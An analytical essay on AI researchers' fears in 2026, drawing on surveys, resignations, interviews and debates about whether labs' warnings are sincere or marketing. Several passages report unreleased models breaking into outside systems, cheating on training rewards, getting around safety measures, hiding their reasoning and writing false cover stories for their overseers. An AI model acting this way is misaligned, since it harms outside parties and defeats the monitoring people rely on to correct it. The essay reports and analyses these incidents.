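Warnings from AI developers became much louder in 2026. Developers may have grown more afraid, those who were already afraid may have felt freer to speak, or journalists may have paid more attention. Older surveys help separate these explanations because they recorded researchers' answers when far fewer people were listening.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

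AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, ran earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 and repeated some of the questions. In one repeated question, on overall impact, researchers divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another, they say whether society should prioritize AI safety research more or less than it does now.

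The table's figures for the first two rounds come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. For 2023, The Decoder reported that 70% of respondents wanted research on reducing AI's risks to be prioritized more.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Where they had published | Two machine learning conferences | The same two | Those two, three more conferences and a journal |
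| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The median researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% over seven years. Between the last two survey rounds, ChatGPT was released and the combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers can apparently come to expect powerful AI much sooner without expecting it to be more dangerous.

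The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a kind of change that a median can hide. The new conferences and the journal don't readily explain the fall, because researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The people who chose to answer may have differed between the two years in some other way. These figures don't support the idea that fear of catastrophe was rising steadily before 2026.

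The share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even if only 100 people had answered the question in each round. But AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published, and the field was growing fast, so the rise could have come from newcomers. For example, if the field had grown from 1,000 researchers to 4,000 and the original 1,000 had kept their opinions, the overall share would still have reached 69% with about 76% of the newcomers in favor.

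The question about safety research also has a baseline that can change, because respondents say whether the research should get more priority than society "currently" gives it. If spending on safety research grew tenfold between two rounds, someone who answered "more" both times would be asking for far more the second time. Support could therefore have grown between 2022 and 2023 even though the percentage hardly moved.

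Belief in runaway progress, the danger that lab employees stressed most in 2026, rose only slightly between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts showed researchers an argument that AI would speed up its own development and cause an intelligence explosion. The share who thought the argument had an about even or better chance of being broadly correct was 51% in 2016 and 54% in 2022.

AI Impacts first asked specifically about human extinction or permanent disempowerment in 2022, so there is no trend since 2016 for those questions. The medians for its two questions were 5% and 10%, depending on the wording, in both 2022 and 2023. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* interprets the 2022 medians as a sign that people who answered the older question had not merely been exaggerating lesser disasters.

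### Surveys about slowing down

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This seems like a large change from October 2023, when, according to The Decoder, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted slower development and 27% were content with the current pace. The remaining 38% or so wanted faster development. Of all respondents, 15.6% wanted it to be "much faster", three times as many as wanted it "much slower".

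The November figure comes from a news report, not the survey's own publication. Without the sample, the response rate and the exact question, it is weak evidence of a trend. Such a result could occur even if opinion hadn't changed. If 35% of researchers still wanted slower development, but were twice as likely as everyone else to answer the survey, they would make up 52% of the respondents.

Wording could also account for part of the difference. The survey Sandle describes was about frontier AI, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who builds tools for reading X-rays might want OpenAI to slow down and still want medical AI to improve as fast as possible.

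The 2024 survey by University College London can't fill the gap between 2023 and 2026 because its question about pace isn't comparable with the one AI Impacts asked. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. The opponents could include people who liked the existing pace, whom AI Impacts would have counted among the 27% who were content.

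Researchers can better detect changes of mind by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panellists gave new forecasts of when rapid progress would arrive and assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years. The round closed before the summer's events, so it can serve as a baseline for later rounds but can't show how those events affected anyone.

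### The events that developers cite

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems that year. In September, Samuel Marks of Anthropic cited such incidents "from multiple developers" to support the claim that nobody can yet align AI reliably. Developers who feared losing control could now support their argument with things AI had done, not just predictions.

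Other developers cite the speed of progress more than any single incident. Some who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July request for tools to slow AI development, said so on its website. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that progress surprised her every few months even though she kept revising her predictions. Shengjia Zhao thought labs were very close to AI that could outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Dawn Song, who tests what AI agents can do, pointed to results showing they could now find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

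Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. He urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions.

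Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him the same week. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* reports that he called the current risk "low" and was worried about systems that could improve themselves.

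Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the median of 10% from AI Impacts' 2022 question about losing control of AI. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's claim is considerably stronger because the survey question set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered. A 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over a century would be about 1% per decade, so someone who puts the chance above 10% for the next decade sees a much more immediate danger. Few people would spread the risk evenly, though, since they expect AI to become more capable.

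Developers at other labs voiced fears at about the same time. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave human extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board that week, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a future in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quotes him as saying that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

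### The November report on unreleased models

By late November 2026, some of the fear was about models that already existed. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

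The sources gave two main reasons. First, more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in training, which can include getting around safety measures. Second, labs have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have written a false "cover story" for the people checking them. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

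Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would do less against a model that nobody can contain, since the 2026 break-in happened during an internal test.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed part of the training of one recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputed that employees are worried.

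Mills's report is good evidence of a serious internal debate, but much weaker evidence that "many" employees had reached the same conclusion. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few compared with the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources worked at neither. People who want to stop a release also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think it is fine.

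### Signs that opinion changed

The November report contains the most direct sign that some developers changed their minds in 2026. People who "no longer" believe that models can be released safely must have believed it before, and their reasons came from testing new models. Sources also told Mills that researchers had been shocked by recent breakthroughs, including an Anthropic mathematician's use of an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

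Some senior AI developers changed what they wanted done. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". In September 2026, he publicly called for the industry to moderate its pace. He might have done this without raising his estimate, if he thought the danger had come closer or that other companies had become more likely to agree. Hubinger, quoting Amodei's essay on the subject, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

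The companies' behaviour was less consistent. OpenAI had taken steps to pause training after the July incident, but it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. If its leaders' opinions had changed, that did not stop the company from starting work on a stronger model.

The high estimates are poor evidence that fears have grown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the field's best-known figures had given similar numbers for years. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. In the 2023 survey, 41% of those asked about the next hundred years gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Showing that Hubinger or Nanda had become more afraid would require knowing what each would have answered a few years earlier.

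### Signs that people became freer to speak

According to Axios, Coxon said that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press. If he was right, at least part of what readers heard in September was an old opinion stated more plainly. The News International's *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down* (2026) describes the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff that week as blunter than any earlier ones from inside the labs.

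Speaking out had also become less risky. By September, more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a warning about losing control of AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, so an employee who repeated it could hardly be accused of disloyalty. Hubinger and Marks both worked at Anthropic when they supported a colleague who had just resigned in protest, although Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity.

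Nolan notes, however, that several researchers, mostly from OpenAI, had already resigned with public warnings over the previous few years. When current employees publicly confirm such a warning, that is better evidence of a new openness than the resignation itself, because they still have jobs to lose.

This openness had limits. Mills's sources spoke anonymously and made several of the harshest complaints, including that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and might choose profits over safety. Employees seem to have become freer to say that AI in general is dangerous, but not to criticise their own bosses or discuss unreleased models. Ordinary commercial confidentiality may explain part of this.

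### Signs that the press paid more attention

Public attention certainly grew. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the news reached the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage and that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators. Many readers were hearing for the first time that AI researchers had been discussing the odds of human extinction for years.

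An increase in press coverage can look like an increase in fear among developers. Suppose ten lab employees are willing to tell a journalist that AI frightens them, and newspapers quote one of them in an ordinary month. After a famous resignation, newspapers quote all ten. Readers see ten times as many frightened developers, though no more developers are frightened than before.

Some important events came before the September surge in attention, so attention was not the only thing that changed. OpenAI disclosed the July incident and paused parts of its frontier development weeks before Coxon resigned, and more than a thousand lab employees had already signed their statement. Thompson had also been talking to people in AI about out-of-control systems for several weeks when the news broke. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the sudden alarm to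 both the incidents and the researchers' warnings, which fits this order of events better than an explanation based on the press alone.

The three causes probably strengthened one another. Journalists follow up on incidents, nervous employees learn from the coverage that others share their fear, and journalists then report each new statement those employees make. Coverage could also change developers' opinions, since most developers work outside the frontier labs and learn about unreleased models from the news.

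Polls of the American public show how hard it is to measure a shift in fears about AI after the fact. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, so the 22-point gap between the lowest and highest results is not evidence that opinion changed during the year.

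## How fear and enthusiasm coexist in the same people

Most of the developers who voiced fears in 2026 kept building AI, and many were enthusiastic about it. The signatories of the short text "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better and warned that it might outrun human control. These views contradict each other only if having more hope means having less fear.

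Some survey questions put excitement and concern on a single scale. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked AI experts whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life, 38% said they felt both equally. A developer who expects AI to cure cancer and wreck democracy might give that answer, but so might one who feels little excitement or concern. Researchers can tell them apart only by asking about hope and fear separately.

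### Separate ratings for risks and benefits

*AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, analyses a survey of 2,352 AI scientists. Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the survey's methods. In March and April 2022, Bao emailed 29,655 people at American institutions who had published research related to AI, and 8% took part. About 63% of respondents were university faculty and 17% were scientists or engineers in industry.

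The scientists rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The benefits in Bao's main analysis were a stronger economy, better national security, better health, and help against terrorism. The risks were worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties, and workers displaced by automation.

The 2025 article sorts the scientists by latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups that nobody has defined in advance. The researchers assume that the sample contains a certain number of hidden groups, each with its own typical ratings. A computer starts with trial values for those ratings and calculates the probability that each scientist belongs to each group. It then adjusts the typical ratings to fit the scientists who probably belong there, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until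 the results barely change. The researchers try different numbers of groups and keep the version that describes the data well without unnecessary groups. They then look at each group's ratings and name it. A scientist who rates every benefit and every risk 6 would probably fall into the group they call "ambivalent".

The table shows the results O'Donovan and colleagues report in the article beside those from the dissertation. In the dissertation, Bao used a related method that first reduces each rating to low, medium or high, and left out some respondents, such as those who said their work was unrelated to AI.

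| Group | Expected effects of AI | Scientists (2025 article) | Public (2025 article) | Scientists (dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High benefits, high risks | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Positive | High benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Sceptical | Low benefits, high risks | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
| Ambiguous | Medium levels of both | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
| Indifferent | Low levels of both | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

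Scientists who expected both large benefits and large risks outnumbered those who were simply positive by two to one. The first group is about the same size under both methods, which makes the result more believable. The share of sceptics is much less reliable, since it more than doubles from one method to the other.

Scientists were more often ambivalent than the public because they had more hope. In the dissertation, Bao compared them with 2,700 American adults surveyed in *Whose AI?*, by Bao, Krause and colleagues. The two groups feared much the same things to the same degree. On average, scientists rated the risk that some people would gain too much power at 5.2, and the public rated it at 5.1. But scientists rated the benefits higher, giving better health 5.3 to the public's 4.0 and a stronger economy 5.2 to the public's 3.7. The public had answered two years earlier, so changes in AI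 may explain part of the gap.

How risky a scientist considered AI barely predicted how beneficial that scientist considered it. Risk ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in benefit ratings.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a somewhat stronger link. They asked 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public to judge short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs". In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.30 among the experts and −0.64 among the public, so perceived risk accounted for about 9% and 41% of the variation in perceived benefit. The link may be stronger among the public because people who know little about a technology judge both its risks and its benefits from one general feeling about it.

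The ambivalent scientists in Bao's survey were also torn about policy. On a five-point scale, they leaned towards agreeing that regulation might slow important scientific progress (3.3). But they mostly disagreed that advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks (2.3).

Bao's list of risks did not include extinction or loss of control, and the scientists answered before ChatGPT existed. "High risk" in this survey means things like inequality and lost jobs, so the survey can't show whether people who fear catastrophe are also enthusiastic about AI.

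### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues suggests that many AI researchers are both hopeful and fearful about AI. When respondents divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of superhuman AI, 68.3% gave good outcomes a higher total than bad ones. Yet 48.4% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, who considered bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

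Optimists made up 68.3% of respondents, and 48.4% of them saw at least a 5% chance of disaster. This group was about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 57.8% who put the chance of disaster that high.

Suppose a researcher assigns a 20% probability to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 20% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. She is an optimist, because she puts 60% on good outcomes and 20% on bad ones. But whether she should welcome superhuman AI depends on how the harm of extinction compares with the benefit of an ordinary good future, which the survey didn't measure.

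The format may have encouraged people to spread their answers. Of all respondents, 64% gave some chance to both extremes, but that figure would include anyone who wrote 1% in each box to avoid seeming dogmatic. The 5% threshold is therefore a better test.

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of the respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If these 671 were typical of the whole sample, at least one researcher in eight both saw a 5% chance of disaster and thought much of the worry about AI was misinformed.

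### How 64 developers managed their feelings

Surveys can't show how people live with such mixed expectations from day to day. *Creating Artificial Intelligence* (Hagtvedt, 2019), a doctoral dissertation in management, is based on interviews with 64 people who were developing machine learning systems in companies and universities. Hagtvedt found the first few by writing to AI organisations, then asked each person to suggest colleagues, preferably ones with different opinions.

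The developers found it hard to predict what their own systems would do, let alone how they would affect society. One compared the work to driving home at night, seeing only as far as the headlights reach. The developers expected AI to advance science and improve people's lives, but also to produce weapons, faulty products and unemployment. One said the uncertainty brought "an equal amount of fear and excitement". A developer whom Hagtvedt calls Jack was helping to build generative AI while predicting that, within ten years, it would produce fake videos of presidents that nobody could tell from real ones.

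Eighteen of the 64 distanced themselves from their fears and carried on as before. Some focused on their technical problems. "Bob" said that researchers like him "do not care too much about what the future might bring", and thought that security and fairness were probably someone else's job. "Sean" considered AI too primitive to be frightening because it was only "very rudimentary multivariable calculus". "Matthew" expected AI to put people out of work but didn't feel very guilty, because it would happen slowly. Others focused on the benefits. "Jenny" imagined a world without poverty or disease and wished she could live long enough to see AI match human intelligence.

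The other 46 instead pictured the possible harm in detail, which made them feel worse for a while, and then set limits on their own work. Some refused certain projects or insisted that a person approve a system's decisions. Others restricted what a system could produce, tested it more thoroughly or asked outsiders to check it. Hagtvedt argues that these limits eased people's worries, though not completely, and let them throw themselves into their work.

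A limit that makes a developer feel better doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. If one engineer refuses to work on a weapon, the company can give the project to another. Hagtvedt relied mainly on developers' own accounts, so the study can't show how well they kept to their limits or whether the limits prevented any harm.

It is also uncertain whether all 64 had mixed feelings. Hagtvedt at first classed the 18 as having none because they sounded excited and unworried. She changed her mind after comparing their interviews with the others and noticing that the 18 had also predicted harm, but a person can predict harm without being troubled by it.

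Sean's comforting belief that powerful AI was far off was easier to hold in 2019 than in 2026, when AI agents have broken into another company's systems. Developers who relied on that belief would now need another way to cope. Anthropic's 2025 interviews with its own staff recorded hope and worry about their jobs, but nobody seems to have published a similar study of how frontier-lab employees cope with the fear of catastrophe.

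### "The benefits are worth the risk"

Developers who fear AI give several reasons for continuing to build it. One of Hagtvedt's interviewees, "Dennis", admitted that his research could help someone build robot soldiers. He described this research as "one more brick in the building of adaptive robots" and thought there would be no science if scientists stopped whenever people might misuse their work.

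This is a serious argument, because giving up AI could also lead to deaths. If AI would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a million people would die for each year without it. But comparing AI now with no AI at all leaves out the option of building it more slowly. Suppose that building it now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that waiting ten years to do more safety research would cut this to 5%. The delay would mean losing ten years of benefits, including ten million lives in this example, but it would halve the chance of losing everything, including all the later benefits.

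Experts and the public also weigh AI's benefits and risks differently. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, a far higher share than among the British public. Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefits predicted experts' overall opinion of AI about three times as strongly as perceived risks did, compared with about twice as strongly for the public. Developers who sincerely think AI is worth the risk may therefore be taking that risk on behalf of people who would refuse it.

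### "Someone less careful would build it anyway"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Anthropic uses a stronger version of this argument to explain why it builds powerful AI. The company says that if such AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders.

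A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose a careless lab is building very powerful AI on its own, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab could do it with only a 10% chance, and if it joins the race, it has a 40% chance of finishing first. Only the lab that finishes first matters in this example. If the careful lab joins, the total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

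This is lower than the 20% risk if it stays out. But competition could also make both labs hurry and test less. The table shows what happens if hurrying makes each lab more dangerous.

| Situation | Careful lab's risk | Careless lab's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It joins and nobody hurries | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| It joins and hurry adds 2 points | 12% | 22% | 18% |
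| It joins and hurry adds 4 points | 14% | 24% | 20% |
| It joins and hurry adds 7 points | 17% | 27% | 23% |

Joining lowers the total risk only if

*p* × (*R* − *r*) > *s*,

where *p* is the careful lab's chance of finishing first, *R* and *r* are the careless and careful labs' risks without any hurry, and *s* is the risk that hurry adds to each. In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points, so joining does more harm than good if hurry adds more than that.

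The careful lab can't fix this just by trying harder to win. If it raised its chance of finishing first to 80%, it could tolerate adding 8 points of risk, but it might have to cut back on testing to do so. The careful lab could also make its rival safer, for example by publishing safety methods that the rival adopts or by supporting stricter laws. If this reduced risk by more than the hurry increased it, *s* would be negative and joining would be even better than it first appeared.

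Nobody has measured *s* for the real race, although the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" evidently think competition matters.

The argument also makes it tempting for every lab to believe that it is the careful one. If two labs each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, both will conclude that they should race, but at least one has misjudged the risks. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about his colleagues' trust in themselves when he resigned from Anthropic.

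For a single engineer, the argument is weaker still. If she turns down a job and the lab hires someone just as good, the race goes on at the same speed, so her joining would do little good or harm. Her effect depends on how she differs from the person who would replace her. She might be more willing to object to a dangerous release, for instance, or better at making models more powerful.

### "Safety research needs the best models"

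Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to solve them without access to such systems. Later events support this. The employees who told Axios in November 2026 that models had written false cover stories had learned of this from tests of models that outsiders couldn't use.

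But this reason applies only to people who work on safety. It doesn't excuse a colleague who works on making the next model more powerful, unless the company couldn't afford the safety research without that work. Researchers can also study a model they didn't help build, so a lab could give outsiders access without hiring them.

Recognising the problem doesn't lead most researchers to work on it. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

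Safety research can also speed up the race. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. This made the models better at following instructions, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Finding a dangerous flaw reduces the risk only if the company fixes it or holds the model back.

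### Absorbing work and high pay

Some reasons explain why developers keep working on AI but don't justify it. Sean told Hagtvedt that AI was "basically the most interesting problem" a person could work on, because it is about what makes humans human. Another developer, "Jacob", was experimenting with a music program when its output began to feed back on itself until it almost seemed to speak to him. He found this "terrifying and amazing at the same time". For someone like Jacob, the fear may be part of the attraction.

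Hagtvedt mentions an older suspicion that the scientists who developed nuclear technology deliberately ignored the consequences. She notes that such accounts rely on memory, which hindsight distorts, whereas she interviewed AI developers while they were still doing the work. She found that the developers who set limits on their work were also absorbed in it, so enjoying AI research doesn't necessarily make people careless, though it could make them less willing to hear that they should stop.

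The influence of money is harder to study, because few people say they are risking a catastrophe for their salary. Money probably works mostly by making people's other reasons seem more convincing. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million of shares if she left her lab this year. The evidence on whether her lab is really more careful than its rivals is unclear, and the shares give her a motive to decide that it is. She may never notice their influence. This doesn't make her conclusion false, but she should ask whether she would accept the same argument from an employee of a rival lab.

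### Those who left

Some developers stopped finding these reasons convincing. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, though he did not accuse the company of behaving badly. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. The company later said former employees could keep their shares. His case shows that the prospect of losing a fortune doesn't keep everyone quiet, but we can't infer from it how many people stay quiet for that reason.

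Research on mixed feelings largely leaves out people who have quit AI development. Hagtvedt interviewed people who were still developing AI, so her study could not include anyone whose fears had already driven them out of the field. It may therefore make living with such fears look easier than it is.

Some people who leave one AI company, however, continue the same work at another. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. He evidently still thought safety researchers should work at a frontier lab, though he had given up on doing so at OpenAI.

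## Whether the stated fears are sincere

Developers who resign in protest, as Leike and Kokotajlo did, are probably sincere. Many critics doubt that the industry as a whole is sincere. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his estimate of the chance of extinction, the company was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a public-relations blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

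### Warnings as advertising

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, describes the incentives for voicing such fears in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (The Batch). If a company's technology could destroy the world, investors may conclude that it is worth a lot. Frightening claims also attract attention easily and let a company's leaders pose as the people who will keep everyone safe. Some supporters of safety laws could earn money by helping companies comply with them.

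Ng also explains how someone could become more alarmist without lying. A researcher makes a mild remark about danger, receives praise and attention, and says something stronger next time. Eventually she feels obliged to stay consistent with her earlier statements. By then she may believe them, so incentives can contribute even to a sincere fear.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the labs' warnings "doom trolling". In a *New York Times* op-ed quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), he suggests that the warnings may help labs recruit engineers in Silicon Valley, where such fears are already common. Anthropic does look for people who share its concerns. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Axios'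 *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Such a question gives applicants a reason to sound more worried than they are, but a company that cared only about its share price would be unlikely to ask it.

Labs also publish "system cards", which describe a new model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine (2026) suggests that frightening ones may be "the best advertising money can't buy". OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included one alarming story without mentioning the prompts and other help people gave the model. Leaving out human help makes a model look more capable and more dangerous than it is, so this omission is better evidence of hype than the fact that a lab published a warning.

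Critics also point to timing. Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls "a pitch deck too". However, investors were already keen. The week the essay appeared, Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* noted reports that Anthropic was on track to raise $20 billion, twice its original target.

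Labs issue warnings and raise money so often that some warnings will come shortly before funding rounds by chance. If a company issued a major warning every month and raised money three times a year, all on random dates, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one of the year's warnings came in the 17 days before a funding round.

### Warnings as lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when companies get governments to write rules that serve the companies' interests, for instance by keeping out competitors. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with free, open-source models, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He repeated the charge in August 2026. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises his argument that a company that has spent billions on a model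 suffers when someone releases a comparable one for free, and that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers. For example, a compulsory audit costing $5 million would take half the budget of a start-up with $10 million but only 0.05% of a lab's $10 billion revenue.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation against a single lab when he wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In August 2026 Amodei denied responsibility for the public's pessimism about AI but acknowledged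 a problem of trust (Fortune, 2026).

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test by examining a particular law than by judging anyone's character. SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic more than it does a start-up. Stricter rules could still hurt developers who give their models away, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

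Those who make the charge also have financial interests. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). Free models create more customers for its chips (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Ng runs several AI businesses. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a warning, it would also discredit much of the reassurance.

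Other critics think companies want less regulation, and talk about future catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harm. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by demanding more evidence that smoking was harmful. Kayser-Bril argues that in 2023, when European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and deepfakes, AI executives instead drew attention to hypothetical disasters. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the executives' language about extinction that September, Kayser-Bril notes, and later pushed to weaken the resulting law. These events are consistent with a deliberate distraction, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that anyone planned one, and governments had other reasons to weaken the law, such as fear of falling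 behind the United States.

### When companies' actions don't match their warnings

In September 2026 Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy of publicly reporting serious incidents.

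Bores's complaint fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted costly rules to drive out small rivals should welcome compulsory audits. Both charges could be true of one company if it wants strict rules for free models and loose ones for its own. They could also be true of different companies, since Sacks was attacking Anthropic and Bores was attacking OpenAI.

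Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that Amodei's proposals were too mild for the dangers Amodei warned about. Amodei wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, but he expected very powerful AI within one or two years. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. Hashim thought such timid proposals made it easy for others to dismiss the warnings as hype, though he did not accuse Amodei of lying. Amodei has since gone further by calling for the whole industry to moderate its pace.

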